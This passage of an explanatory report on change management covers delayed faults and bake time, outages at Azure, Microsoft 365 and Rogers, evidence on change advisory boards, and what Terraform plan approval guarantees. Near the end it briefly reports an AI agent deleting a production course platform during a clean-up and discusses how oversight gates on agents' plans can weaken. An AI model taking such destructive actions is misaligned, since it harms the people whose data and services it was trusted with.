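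Rare inputs cause a third kind of delay. A fault that affects one request in 100,000 appears about every three hours on 10 canary servers that each handle one request a second, and every 100 seconds once all 1,000 servers have the new code. These rates assume that the inputs arrive at random, but some come only at the end of the tax year, or when a customer first uses a new option, as with the policy that crashed Google's quota check in June 2025.

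A fault can also appear late because it depends on load. Suppose the new formula makes one extra database query per request, and the database has room for 500 more queries a second. The canary adds only 10. A daytime rollout would overload the database about halfway through. At night, with a tenth of the traffic, even the full rollout adds only 100 queries a second, so the database isn't overloaded until traffic rises the next morning.

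Finally, a change may be harmless until a later change interacts with it. The formula might require a space in every postcode, and six months later the team that runs the address service might remove the spaces. A canary of the second change can catch the problem, but only if the address team also watches for errors in the shop. Sometimes the later event is an automatic shift of traffic, which operators may not treat as a change.

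### What a day of bake time can catch

The simplest model of a delayed fault assumes that it strikes at random, at a constant rate. If the average delay is *m* days and servers fail independently, the chance of seeing the fault at least once on *k* servers in *t* days is

1 − e^(−*kt*/*m*)

If the fault takes an average of 30 days to appear, the probability of seeing it on one server in one day is 1 − e^(−1/30), or 3.3%. The table gives the probabilities for more servers and longer periods.

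| Canary | Caught in 1 day | Caught in 7 days | Bake time for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 server | 3.3% | 21% | 90 days |
| 10 servers, independent failures | 28% | 90% | 9 days |
| 100 servers, independent failures | 96% | Almost 100% | 22 hours |
| Any number, if the trigger is a condition of the whole system | 3.3% | 21% | 90 days |

When servers fail independently, the team needs about 90 server-days of observation and can get them by adding servers or waiting longer. But when a system-wide condition such as a traffic peak triggers the fault, all the canary servers are exposed to it at the same time or not at all, so adding servers doesn't help reveal the fault sooner.

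Extra canary servers help most against independent faults, which also do less harm after a full rollout than system-wide triggers. An independent fault would strike one of the shop's 1,000 servers about every 43 minutes, and engineers could restart each server while the others kept running. A system-wide trigger could stop all 1,000 at once.

The risk from a leak or an expiring certificate is close to zero until a particular day and then close to certain, so a constant rate describes it poorly. When the delay is fixed, a bake time catches the fault only if it lasts longer than the delay.

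| Kind of fault | When a longer bake time helps | Whether more canary servers help | A more direct check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow accumulation | If it lasts until the limit, or the team follows the trend | Slightly, by making the trend clearer | Measure growth in memory and disk use |
| Date | If the date falls within it | No | Read expiry dates and set test clocks forward |
| Rare input | If the input arrives in time | Yes, if inputs arrive at random | Test blank, invalid and unusual values |
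| Full-system load | If it includes a peak | Only when they are a large share of the system | Test above the expected peak |
| Later change | If the later change arrives in time | No | Test the later change with the programs that depend on it |

### Azure Front Door: a crash after the health checks

Even a very short delay before a fault appears can defeat a staged rollout. Azure Front Door is Microsoft's worldwide network of servers that receives web traffic and passes it on to customers' websites and Microsoft's own services. On 29 October 2025, a faulty customer configuration passed the network's health checks and spread widely before servers that had loaded it crashed.

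The size of the early stages didn't matter. Suppose, for example, that servers crash five minutes after loading a file and the rollout waits one minute between stages. Four more stages will begin before the first crash, whether the first stage has one server or a thousand.

The delay also made recovery harder. Azure Front Door keeps a copy of the "last known good" configuration so that engineers can roll back to it. The faulty configuration had passed its checks, so the system saved it as the last known good one. In that situation, operators have to find an older copy or remove the fault from the saved one before a rollback can work.

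Users of Microsoft 365, a package of email and office services, felt the effects from 15:45 UTC, according to Microsoft's customer notice *MO1181369* (2025). According to CRN's *Microsoft’s Eight-Hour Azure Outage*, Microsoft blocked further configuration changes, began sending out the last known good configuration at 17:40 and started recovering servers by hand at 18:45. The outage ended at 00:05, so more than six of its eight hours came after Microsoft began sending out that configuration. Microsoft slowed this part of the recovery deliberately. Boston University's *RESOLVED* (2025), a notice to the university's users, explains that a gradual recovery prevented overload as dependent services returned.

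Microsoft has since added validation and rollback controls. The obvious rule for the saved copy is to call a configuration good only after it has run long enough for the slowest failure the checks should catch to appear, and to keep several older copies. However, restoring an older copy discards any valid changes customers made since.

### Microsoft 365: a July fix that failed in November

People began losing access to Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, at 16:20 UTC on 12 November 2026. *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* (Redmond, 2026) reports that the outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes. It also disrupted Teams, SharePoint and other services, particularly the parts that depend on Exchange. *Microsoft Outage* (Tsai, 2026) collects press reports of disrupted government systems in Japan and of doctors who could not send patients updates about their medication.

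Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026) quotes Microsoft's preliminary report of 15 November. The fault came from a fix that Microsoft began installing in July on its network gateways, the servers through which users reach Exchange Online and many other services. The fix went through the company's staged rollout over several weeks, and engineers saw no problems. It then ran worldwide for more than three months without harm.

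The fix contained a bug that caused lock contention. A lock allows only one part of a program to use a piece of data at a time, while the other parts wait. A server with more processor cores runs more parts at once, so more of them can be waiting for the same lock. Constantin (2026) explains in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* that, under heavy load, the waiting used up the server's processor time and memory. Microsoft had run its load tests on older, weaker machines with fewer cores, where the bug was less likely to appear. According to Microsoft's final *Post Incident Report* (20 November 2026), the bug affected only a configuration used by Exchange Online and was absent from standard Windows, so other Windows users could not have found it first.

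Three months without trouble is weak evidence that a fault of this kind is rare. The upper bound of 3/*n* used earlier for requests also works for days. After 100 days without an outage, the 95% upper bound on the rate is 3/100 a day, or one outage every 33 days. Running more servers does not lower that bound if the trigger is a condition of the whole system.

Microsoft lists three conditions that together triggered the bug in November:

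- Planned maintenance had reduced the gateways' capacity.
- Traffic from Teams had moved onto the gateways that Exchange Online uses.
- North American traffic was at its daily peak.

The Teams traffic moved at 01:07 UTC on 12 November, about 15 hours before the outage, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Says More Than 80% of Gateway Servers Went Unresponsive* (2026). Microsoft routinely moves services between its two separate gateway systems to avoid disruption. Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service, which the preliminary report attributed to an "unrelated issue" and the final report to planned maintenance. If the final report is right, at least part of the loss was itself a change, and engineers could perhaps have postponed or reversed it once the Teams traffic arrived. But Microsoft considers all three conditions together to be within normal limits, so engineers who didn't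 know about the bug had little reason to intervene.

Conditions that are harmless separately can cause a failure when they combine. To use invented numbers, suppose the shop's 1,000 servers each handle one request a second at peak, and a hidden bug freezes any server that receives more than 1.4. Removing 140 servers for maintenance raises the load on the rest to 1.16, and adding 20% more traffic with every server running raises it to 1.2. Either change alone is safe. Together they put 1,200 requests a second on 860 servers, or 1.395 each. If three more servers then fail for any reason, the load on the remaining 857 passes 1.4, and they all freeze.

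Microsoft's gateways failed in a similar way. When a server stopped responding, the traffic management system sent its users to healthy servers, which then became more likely to hit the same bug. In under two hours, more than 80% of the servers stopped responding. Gaps between regional groups of servers should have contained the failure, but Information Age quotes Microsoft as saying that "a separate issue" prevented this. Engineers took about three hours to establish that the extra load came from missing servers and that total traffic had not risen.

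After the Teams traffic moved, isolated servers in some regions began to fail hours before the main outage. These failures were the closest thing Microsoft had to a canary result, although a few failed servers among so many may not have looked unusual.

Restarting the servers did not help because waiting traffic overwhelmed them as soon as they came back, an example of metastable failure. Microsoft's automated recovery system could not handle a failure this widespread. Charles Lamanna, the Microsoft executive who published a shortened version of the preliminary report, wrote that normal rollback, "flighting" (Microsoft's word for staged release) and feature flags could not quickly revert a bug that was several months old. Engineers instead wrote an update that restored the affected code's earlier behaviour.

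Microsoft began installing the repair update at 07:20 UTC on 13 November, 15 hours after the outage started. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) describes how it brought servers back in batches, beginning with Asia Pacific and then Europe. In the meantime, Teams, SharePoint and the file service OneDrive could move to the other gateway system. Exchange Online, which had the most traffic, could not, "for scale reasons". Users were affected until 16:10, almost nine hours after the repair began.

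Microsoft's account changed as its investigation went on. The company first traced the problem to an earlier network capacity upgrade and said that neither a cyberattack nor AI agents were involved, in a public statement quoted by Tsai. Office Watch, working from the preliminary report, said that no email had been lost. The final report says that some messages never reached their recipients, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026). Anyone using outages as evidence about gates should therefore wait for the final report where there is one.

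### What the remedies cost

A longer bake time, the simplest remedy, would have been a poor choice here. Microsoft would have had to wait more than three months, leaving most servers without the fix for the original problem, and even then a small early stage would not have carried enough traffic to reproduce the cascade. Long waits also make changes accumulate. A team that releases daily and bakes each version for 30 days has 30 versions in progress at once. If it releases monthly instead, each release contains a month of changes, and a fault is harder to trace.

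To get early warning of memory leaks, a team can leave a few servers running without a restart while the others receive new releases as usual. These servers will run out of memory first. They will miss security fixes, so the team has to limit how long they run or what they can reach.

Load tests on the right hardware would have been more likely to find Microsoft's bug, because it depended on load and on the number of cores. But the newest servers are expensive to set aside for testing, and simulated traffic may still differ from the real mix. A cheaper method is to concentrate live traffic. In a group of 20 servers, the shop's engineers could take 10 out of service and let the other 10 carry twice their usual load. In the example above, those 10 would freeze at 1.4 requests a second and reveal the bug while the other 980 servers kept working. Some customers would see errors, so the engineers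 need a quick way to end the test and should avoid running it when capacity is already short.

Limits on automatic failover (the transfer of traffic away from failed servers) would have addressed the spread itself. If the shop refuses to send any server more than 1.3 requests a second, its 860 remaining servers can handle 1,118 of the 1,200 requests. About 7% of customers then get an error, which is much better than losing the whole site. But on a day when the servers have no hidden bug and could have handled 1.4, the shop turns those customers away unnecessarily. The engineers also have to choose the limit without knowing what load triggers the bug, and a limit of 1.5 would have given no protection.

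Barriers between regions have a similar drawback, because each region needs enough spare capacity to survive without help from the others. Microsoft already had barriers, but they failed when needed. An operator can test a barrier by deliberately overloading one region, but this puts real customers at risk unless the operator has a realistic copy of the system to test on.

Keeping a feature flag for several months would make a change faster to reverse, but the old code must then keep working with everything released since, and someone has to test it. With 20 flags, there are more than a million combinations of settings, far too many to test. Old flags can also be dangerous, as Knight Capital discovered when it reused one. A reasonable compromise is to keep flags longest for changes to shared components, such as gateways, where a late fault would affect many services.

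It is too early to judge Microsoft's choice of remedies. Its planned repairs run into 2027, and some have no date yet, according to *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, 365Fanatic's summary of the final report.

An AI's plan can also succeed at every checkpoint and leave a delayed fault behind. If an agent installs a 90-day certificate, the plan should include a renewal date and the name of someone responsible for renewal after the agent has finished. If the agent proposes to move traffic between gateways, the evaluator also needs to know two things that aren't in the list of steps: how much capacity is out for maintenance and when the next peak is due. Even with both facts, an evaluator who approved the Teams move on 12 November could not have known about the bug. The executor would still need to watch for isolated server failures over the following hours and keep a way to move the traffic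 back.

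## Does approval by a change advisory board prevent outages?

There is no good evidence that change advisory boards prevent outages in general, but the two studies critics cite most often do not show that boards are useless. Sending every change to a board delays releases, and neither study found any gain in reliability. A board may still catch faults in a small number of risky changes, if those changes reach it. In July 2022, the Canadian telecoms company Rogers lost its whole network because of a change that had skipped the higher levels of approval after a formula rated it low risk.

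### How a board works

Change advisory boards come from ITIL, a collection of advice on running IT services that a British government agency began publishing in the late 1980s. Forrester's *Ringing Down The Curtain On Change Management Theater*, by an analyst with long experience of such boards, describes a weekly or fortnightly meeting at which senior managers and engineers hear change requests. The process is meant to coordinate teams, reduce risk and leave a record for auditors.

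Auditors care about separation of duties, the rule that the author of a change must not be the only person to approve it. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* cites the payment card industry's security standard and the risk framework used by US federal agencies as examples of frameworks with this rule. The rule does not require a board. DORA argues that a recorded approval from one colleague satisfies it.

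A board normally works from a change request, a form that describes the change, its timing, the systems it affects, the tests done so far and the plan for reversing it. Members seldom read the code or settings. Forrester adds that requests usually describe only the technical effect of a failure, so members may not know how a failure would affect the business. But a board can see every team's plans together. If the shop's payment team wants to move its database on the same night that the network team replaces a router, the board can schedule the changes for different nights.

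ITIL divides changes into three types, which take different routes.

| Type | Example from the shop | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Adding one more server of a familiar kind | Nobody each time, because the procedure has approval in advance |
| Normal | Moving the checkout database | A manager, or the board if the risk is high |
| Emergency | Blocking an attack in progress | A small group at short notice, with most of the paperwork afterwards |

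Boards need this sorting because they have little time for each change. The average British financial firm in one review made about 35,000 changes in 2019, according to FinTech Futures' *More than 90% of UK’s financial firms still rely on legacy tech*. A board that reviewed all of them in a weekly two-hour meeting would have about 11 seconds for each.

### What DORA's surveys found

The best-known evidence against boards comes from the DORA research programme. *Accelerate* (Forsgren, Humble and Kim, 2018) is based on more than 23,000 survey responses from over 2,000 organisations, collected between 2014 and 2017. The researchers invited people through mailing lists and social media, and asked them to pass the invitation on. Respondents reported on their own organisations' practices and results.

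The survey compared four arrangements: approval by an outside body, approval of high-risk changes only, peer review, and no approval process. External approval correlated with longer lead times (the time from finished code to production), less frequent deployment and slower recovery from failures, but not with the change failure rate. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes the book's conclusion that external approval is worse than no approval process. Approval of only high-risk changes did not correlate with performance, according to a passage quoted in mattorb's *Book thoughts and notes accelerate*.

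DORA returned to the question in 2019 with almost 1,000 respondents. Those whose organisations required an outside body or a senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. DORA again found no evidence that formal approval went with fewer failed changes. (One sentence in the 2019 report, read literally, says that earlier research had linked heavy approval to lower failure rates. The rest of the passage argues the opposite, so this is probably a slip.)

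The finding about speed is convincing, partly because it is nearly true by definition. DORA groups teams by four measures, two of which are lead time and deployment frequency. A board that meets once a fortnight lengthens the lead time of every change that waits for it, so part of the 2.6 figure may reflect the waiting alone. The low performers were also only 12% of the sample, or about 120 people.

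The finding about failures is weaker. DORA notes that organisations often add approvals after releases go wrong. Boards would then be most common where systems were already fragile, and a failure rate no better than average could mean that the board had lowered a rate that used to be higher. Company size may also distort the comparison, because DORA found that organisations with more than 5,000 employees performed worse. It suggests both heavy processes and tightly connected systems as reasons.

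The survey could also miss a board's benefit because it measures failure coarsely. The lowest band in DORA's 2019 results covers failure rates from 0 to 15%, so a team whose board cut its rate from 5% to 2.6% would stay in the same band.

Another problem is that the failure rate per release exaggerates the real drawbacks of large releases. DORA found support for the idea that extra approvals lead to larger, less frequent releases, which fail more often. Suppose two teams each make 20 small changes, and each change has a 1% chance of a fault. The first team releases its changes separately, so 1% of its releases fail. The second combines them into one release, which has an 18% chance of failing. If the second team has a board that removes half the faults, that chance falls to 9.5%. A survey would still show a failure rate nearly ten times as high for the second team, even though it let through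 half as many faults.

Self-reports add further uncertainty. In a foreword to *Accelerate*, the software engineer Martin Fowler recommends the book but notes that its surveys measure perceptions and may not represent the wider industry. Toby Weston of Deutsche Bank, which ran DORA's survey internally, warns in the Team Topologies article that experienced teams may judge themselves more harshly than inexperienced ones. *A review of Accelerate*, by a practising engineer, accepts most of the book's advice but questions its claim to have validated it scientifically.

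Forrester's *The New Change Management*, also based on a survey, reports that effective change management had one of the strongest correlations with high availability in its research, but that sending every change to a board had no correlation with availability, business results or the change failure rate. Forrester gives no sample size and does not define "effective", and people whose systems rarely fail may be more inclined to call their process effective. The contrast still fits the finding in *Accelerate* that merely having a board did not predict performance, since a firm can have a board and send it only a few changes.

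### What a 90% approval rate means

The second study has the advantage of using records of changes as well as opinions. In February 2021 the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms in Britain, published a review of how they change their technology. Its staff analysed about a million changes from 2019 and 20,000 related incidents, then added questionnaires and workshops, according to Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* (2021). Only 1.6% of changes led to an incident, but that still meant 13,767 incidents. (Those two figures imply about 860,000 changes, which fits the "nearly a million" in Osborne Clarke's *FCA publishes analysis of risks and impact of new technology* (2021) better than the "over one million" in other accounts.)

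Boards approved 93% of the major changes they reviewed. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021) reports that some firms' boards rejected no changes all year. The FCA said this raised questions about boards' effectiveness, and Osborne Clarke describes the pattern as a tendency to rubber-stamp. Most firms had told the FCA they were confident in their ability to assess major changes, but Osborne Clarke suspects they overestimated that ability.

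A board with a high approval rate can still be useful, because most changes are sound and should be approved. Suppose 500 of 10,000 proposed changes are faulty. A board that stops half of the faulty changes and wrongly refuses 2% of the sound ones approves 95.6% of all changes and nearly halves the failure rate. A board that refuses the same number of changes at random has the same approval rate but leaves the failure rate about the same.

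| Board | Faulty changes refused | Sound changes refused | Approval rate | Failure rate of approved changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 250 of 500 | 190 of 9,500 | 95.6% | 2.6% |
| Random | 22 of 500 | 418 of 9,500 | 95.6% | 5% |
| Refuses nothing | 0 of 500 | 0 of 9,500 | 100% | 5% |

A low approval rate would not show that a board prevents outages either. If 5% of proposed changes would fail, a board that refused 30% of them at random would look strict, but 5% of the changes it approved would still fail.

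The British figures put bounds on the share of faulty changes that the boards caught. FinTech Futures gives a failure rate of 3.8% for major changes. If the boards saw 1,000 major changes, they refused 70 and approved 930, of which about 35 then caused an incident. The boards therefore caught between none and two thirds (70 of 105) of the faulty changes, depending on how many of the refused changes would have caused an incident. This assumes that all major changes went to a board and that no refused change went ahead later.

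The boards that refused nothing are a clearer case, since they stopped no faulty change that way. They could still have helped, because teams may prepare more carefully if they expect questions, and members may ask for another test or a different date before they approve. The regulator suggested that boards might act more as "flight control" than as a check on quality, which would mean they mainly keep changes from interfering with each other.

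Comparing changes by route is also a poor guide to whether review works. Major changes got the most scrutiny but were about twice as likely as others to cause an incident, which the regulator attributes to their complexity. Emergency changes, which often miss the usual checks, were less likely to fail. The regulator could not explain this with confidence, but suggested that staff may be more alert in an emergency or that an incident may already be open. Staff might then record a further fault under the existing incident, making the change appear successful.

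The same review offers some support for governance more broadly. Firms that had had arrangements for overseeing changes for more than a year had proportionally fewer incidents from changes. The FCA also said that firms with strong governance and risk management made more successful changes. But firms that released often and automated more of the work also had higher success rates. These are all correlations, and well-run firms probably do several of these things at once.

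Even a perfect board could prevent only the incidents that changes cause. Changes were the root cause of 24% of the high-severity incidents in the review. They caused 17% of the nearly 1,000 "material incidents" that firms reported to the regulator in 2019 (Moyle, Traill and Tyndall, 2021, *Implementing technology change successes and pitfalls in financial services*).

A firm could measure its own board's effect by randomly choosing which medium-risk changes the board reviews. To detect a fall from 5% to 2.5% in the share of proposed changes that cause a failure, at the significance level and power used in the earlier canary example, it would need about 900 changes in each group. A firm with 95 changes a day would reach that number in under three weeks if it included all of them, and would need longer if it included only some. Neither DORA nor the British regulator ran such an experiment.

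### Rogers: how success lowered the risk rating

In 2022, Rogers's mobile, home internet and business networks across Canada all depended on the same core network. On 8 July, Rogers engineers were in the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade to that core, and the first five had gone well. At 4:43 a.m. they deleted a filter from the distribution routers, which pass traffic and routing information to the core. The core began to fail within two minutes. More than 12 million customers lost service for about 26 hours, and many could not reach emergency services.

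Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), which Canada's telecoms regulator commissioned, traces the fault to the deletion of the filter that had limited how many internet routes the distribution routers passed on. Without it, they flooded the core routers with more routes than the core routers could process, and there was no overload limit to protect them. Staff had deleted the filter to tidy up the configuration, and the audit meant to check such changes did not flag the error.

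Rogers first rated the upgrade as high risk. Its formula gave credit for earlier successes, so the rating fell to medium and then, for the change that caused the outage, to low. The low rating meant that the change did not need extra scrutiny, higher-level approval or a laboratory test. Xona Partners says the industry normally treats this kind of routing change as high risk and tests it in a laboratory first.

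The formula had two flaws. First, it used earlier phases to predict the risk of a later one. They are good evidence only if they do similar things, and deleting this filter was a new kind of step. Even if every phase had carried the same risk, five successes would have been weak evidence, because they are compatible, at the 95% level, with a failure rate as high as 45% per phase. Second, it reduced the whole rating after a run of successes. Such a run may lower the estimated chance of a fault, but it doesn't reduce the blast radius, and a change to the routes entering the core could still take down the entire network.

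Rogers told the regulator that its upgrade process included project approval, a design document, a risk assessment and testing (Futuriom, *Rogers Comes Clean on July 8 Outage*, 2022). Its technology chief, Ron McKenzie, told members of parliament that testing could not have anticipated the failure (Reevely, *Rogers executives tell MPs outage was unprecedented incident*, 2022). He may be right that an ordinary test would have missed it, because a lab test reveals such a flood only if the routers carry a realistic number of routes. But because the change was rated low risk, nobody was required to attempt a test like that.

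The outage is therefore weak evidence about whether senior approvers catch faults, because the change did not have to go to them. It is much better evidence about how changes are sorted into approval routes. The formula that chose the route was itself a gate, and passing it allowed this change to skip several later gates.

Better coordination could also have shortened the outage. Rogers made several changes in the same maintenance window, so engineers did not know which one to reverse. They first concentrated on the core routers, but the fault was in the distribution routers. They also lacked access to the error logs, because their management network depended on the failed core. They took about 14 hours to find the cause. A board that saw the whole schedule could have spread the changes over several nights, even if its members did not understand routing.

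Rogers has since replaced the formula. The new one would have rated the July change as high risk. This is reassuring but unsurprising, since its designers knew about the outage. Xona Partners cautions that Rogers can find out how well such a complex formula works only by using it.

A company that gates an AI agent's plans by risk score, as Google does, could make the same mistake. If the score fell each time the agent succeeded, then after 200 successful restarts the agent might be allowed to change a router without review. It would be safer to count successes separately for each type of action and to set a minimum level of review based on how much of the system the action can affect.

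### Peer review and automated checks

DORA recommends replacing most board approval with peer review within the team, arguing that people far from a change may not understand its implications. The version control system can record the review for auditors, and automated rules can then block a change the reviewer approved, for example if it would raise storage costs above a set amount. DORA would leave boards to coordinate teams, improve the process and settle business trade-offs.

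This is sensible advice, but DORA's evidence for it compares the performance of whole organisations and doesn't count the faults that reviewers find or miss. In Zhang and colleagues' study, developers caught 37% of upgrade failures before release. That figure is only a rough guide to how much review catches, because it covers every method of detection and may leave out faults that a colleague spotted so early that nobody reported them.

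Peer reviewers can also miss problems because they often share the author's assumptions and give much of their attention to whether the code is readable and well organised. They may know nothing about another team's plans for the same night.

Automated policy checks apply the same rules to every change at any hour. The bank Morgan Stanley has moved toward them. One of its engineers once counted 81 steps to create and approve the paperwork for a single line of code, according to the Team Topologies article. One of that article's authors runs a company that sells software for tracking changes. *Automated Change Management* (Paul, 2022) describes how the bank uses data from development to assess each change and approves some automatically. Paul reports faster delivery and lower risk.

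An automated check is only as reliable as its rule, as the failures of Facebook's audit tool and CrowdStrike's validator showed. It also can't be used to judge whether a change is a good idea. For example, a rule can confirm that a new delivery price is a positive number, but a person has to notice that the price is for the wrong country.

The table below judges, with hindsight, which check could have caught the faults behind Rogers' outage and four earlier cases.

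| Fault | Board reading a request | Colleague reading the change | Automated check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogers deleted a routing filter | Possibly, if the request mentioned it and a member knew routing | Probably, with the right expertise | Yes, with a limit on the number of routes |
| Knight Capital missed one of eight servers | No, because the plan was correct | Yes, by inspecting all the servers | Yes, by comparing the versions installed |
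| CrowdStrike's rule used a 21st field | Very unlikely | Possibly, by comparing the rule with the sensor's code | Yes, by counting the values the code supplied |
| Cloudflare's query returned duplicate traits | Very unlikely | Possibly | Yes, by checking the file's size before release |
| Microsoft's July fix could freeze a busy server | Very unlikely | Possibly, but lock problems are hard to see | Only with a heavy load test on the right hardware |

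The automated checks look better in hindsight, because it is easy to write a rule for a fault that has already happened. Even so, a board looks like the weakest check for most of these faults, because a change request would rarely include the details that mattered.

An operator can therefore check every change with automated rules, have a knowledgeable colleague review most of them, and send a board only the few that affect several teams or could take down the whole system. When an AI writes the plan, the colleague should be someone who knows the target system and reads the exact commands. A manager who reads the agent's own summary, like a board that reads a change request, sees only what the author included.

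## What does approving a plan before it is applied guarantee?

Approving a saved Terraform plan guarantees that Terraform will attempt the listed actions, with the values shown, and no others. It does not guarantee that the actions will succeed or that the plan is based on accurate information about the system. The approver still sees more than a change advisory board usually does, because Terraform computes the list from the same files and records it will use to make the changes.

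### How Terraform makes and applies a plan

Terraform, a tool made by HashiCorp, manages servers, databases, network rules and other infrastructure, known as resources. Engineers write a configuration, a set of files describing the resources they want, and Terraform works out the steps. To do this, it needs a state file that records which real resources it manages. If the configuration describes a database called "orders", the state file links that name to a specific database at AWS. According to HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State*, early prototypes used labels on the cloud resources instead, but not every resource can be labeled.

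A change goes through six steps:

1. An engineer edits the configuration.
2. Terraform refreshes its records by asking the cloud provider for the current settings of every resource in the state file.
3. It compares those settings with the configuration.
4. It lists the actions that would remove the differences, and can save the list as a plan file.
5. A person or a program approves or rejects the plan.
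6. Terraform locks the state file so that no other run can alter it, carries out the actions, records the results and releases the lock.

HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference* gives the rules for step 4. Terraform creates any resource that is in the configuration but not in the state file, and destroys any that is in the state file but not in the configuration. If a resource is in both but its settings differ, Terraform updates it in place where the cloud provider allows this. Otherwise it destroys the resource and creates a replacement.

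When an engineer runs `terraform apply` without a saved plan, Terraform creates a new plan and prompts the engineer to type "yes". With a saved plan, there is no prompt. HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* explains that passing the file to Terraform counts as approval, even for deletions. Terraform therefore doesn't check whether anyone has read the plan, so a company that wants to require review has to build that requirement into the system that runs `terraform plan` and `terraform apply`.

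Reviewers can also approve a plan that differs from the one Terraform applies. Many teams attach a preview to each proposed change, then generate a new plan when they are ready to apply the change. HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* advises checking the new plan too, because other changes made in the meantime may have altered the result.

### A plan that replaces a database

Suppose an engineer at the online shop decides to encrypt the orders database, and also labels a server with the name of its team. This invented plan, slightly shortened, is the result:

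```
  # aws_db_instance.orders must be replaced
-/+ resource "aws_db_instance" "orders" {
      ~ id                = "db-4821" -> (known after apply)
      ~ storage_encrypted = false -> true # forces replacement
        # (31 unchanged attributes hidden)
    }

  # aws_instance.checkout will be updated in-place
  ~ resource "aws_instance" "checkout" {
      ~ tags = {
          + "Team" = "payments"
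        }
    }

Plan: 1 to add, 1 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

The engineer changed one word, setting encryption from "false" to "true", and the plan would replace the database. The symbol `-/+` means that Terraform will destroy the existing database and then create a new one. A comment beside the encryption setting gives the reason for the replacement. The last line counts one resource to destroy, but the count would be the same for a spare server, so the reader has to find out which resource it refers to.

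The new database will have the same name and settings, but it will be empty unless the configuration specifies a backup to restore. Engineers can configure Terraform to create the replacement before destroying the original, which shortens the interruption but doesn't copy any orders to the new database.

### What the saved plan fixes and leaves open

HashiCorp's *Terraform Resource Instance Change Lifecycle*, a document for developers, states the exact guarantee. Terraform works with each cloud through a plug-in called a provider. If the plan shows a known value, such as 100 gigabytes of storage, the provider must produce that value or return an error. Terraform also plans each resource a second time during the apply step and compares the result with the first plan. However, providers built with the original development kit are exempt from some of these errors. A faulty provider could also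 hide a difference, because Terraform compares the values that the provider reports.

A value marked "known after apply" in a Terraform plan can turn out to be anything of the right type. Cloud Posse's *terraform unknown at plan time* gives the example of a new server's address, which Terraform can't determine until the cloud has created the server. This is usually harmless, but if a firewall rule admits traffic from an address that is still unknown, the approver doesn't know whom the rule will let in.

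The plan also describes settings but leaves out most of their consequences. It may correctly show that a server will have half its current memory, but not that the checkout program needs more. The plan shows even less about scripts. Engineers can have Terraform run a script, known as a provisioner, after it creates a server. HashiCorp's *Use provisioners to perform post-apply operations* recommends trying every alternative first, because Terraform cannot predict what such scripts do. A script could empty a table in the orders database while the plan showed only one new server.

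An approved plan may also stop partway through. HashiCorp's *Apply Terraform configuration* explains that when an action fails, Terraform records what it has completed, unlocks the state file and exits without reversing anything. By default it runs up to ten actions at once, so several others may already have finished. In the shop's plan, Terraform could delete the orders database and then fail to create the encrypted one because the engineer's account lacks permission to use the encryption key, leaving the shop with no orders database.

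HashiCorp's *Terraform Rollback and Infrastructure Recovery Best Practices* recommends restoring the earlier configuration and applying it. In this case, that would create an unencrypted database with the earlier settings but no orders in it. Restoring an earlier state file would not help either, because that file contains Terraform's records, not the customers' data.

### Changes after approval

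Terraform rejects a saved plan if the state file has changed since it made the plan. According to a forum reply in *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, the plan file records the state file's serial number, which increases with each new version, and its lineage, an identifier that all versions share. Both must match exactly when someone applies the plan. Terraform can't directly show how a new plan differs from the rejected one, but a reply in *Showing what has changed on stale plan* suggests printing both as text and comparing them.

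The serial number shows only whether Terraform's records have changed. In a HashiCorp tutorial, readers save a plan that uploads a file to a storage bucket, delete the bucket by hand, and then apply the plan. Terraform accepts the plan because the state file still lists the bucket, and the upload fails. That failure is obvious and harmless, but others could be much worse. Suppose the shop approves a plan on Monday to delete a database that nobody uses, and on Tuesday another team connects a program to it. The state file doesn't change, so Terraform still accepts the plan on Wednesday and deletes the database.

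A fresh plan on Wednesday would not have helped, because a program's connection is not one of the database's settings. Refreshing finds many changes that people make outside Terraform, but HashiCorp promises only a best effort. Some settings, such as certain passwords, can be written but not read back, and others may be too new for the provider to query. According to IBM, recent versions of Terraform report an outside change only if it relates to something the plan proposes to modify.

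Refreshing is also slow. Each query takes hundreds of milliseconds. At 300 milliseconds each, querying 10,000 resources would take 50 minutes one at a time, or five minutes ten at a time. Cloud providers also limit how often customers can send queries. For these reasons, large users often turn refreshing off, and Terraform then plans from the values last recorded in the state file.

### A correct plan from a wrong state file

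If the state file is wrong, Terraform can follow its rules perfectly and still produce a disastrous plan. Let *C* be the set of resources in the configuration, and *S* the set in the state file that still exist after refreshing. Terraform then

- creates everything in *C* but not in *S*
- destroys everything in *S* but not in *C*.

A real resource that is missing from *S* has no effect on either list. Refreshing doesn't reveal it, because Terraform checks only the resources already in the state file.

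Suppose the shop's production site consists of a checkout server, a load balancer and the orders database. A separate configuration describes a test site with one server, which nobody has created yet. The table shows the plans that different state files would produce.

| Configuration | State file | Plan | Result if someone approves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Correct | No changes | None |
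| Production | Missing | 3 to add, 0 to destroy | A duplicate site, or errors where names are already taken |
| Production | Correct except that the database is missing | 1 to add, 0 to destroy | A second, empty database, or an error |
| Test site | Production's | 1 to add, 3 to destroy | The shop and its orders are gone |

The plan in the second row destroys nothing, which makes it look safe. The main danger may come later, when someone tries to remove the duplicates and has to tell them apart from the originals. Grigorev's *How I Dropped Our Production Database* describes how an AI agent deleted the DataTalks.Club course platform during such a clean-up.

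State files go missing for ordinary reasons, such as an engineer moving to a new laptop. IBM's *v1.1.0/v1.1.1 Bug* also documents two versions of Terraform that sometimes emptied the state file while reporting success. HashiCorp's *Running a Terraform code on HCP Terraform Enterprise that manages tfe provider* describes a separate problem, in which the provider had no permission to read existing resources, so Terraform planned to create them again.

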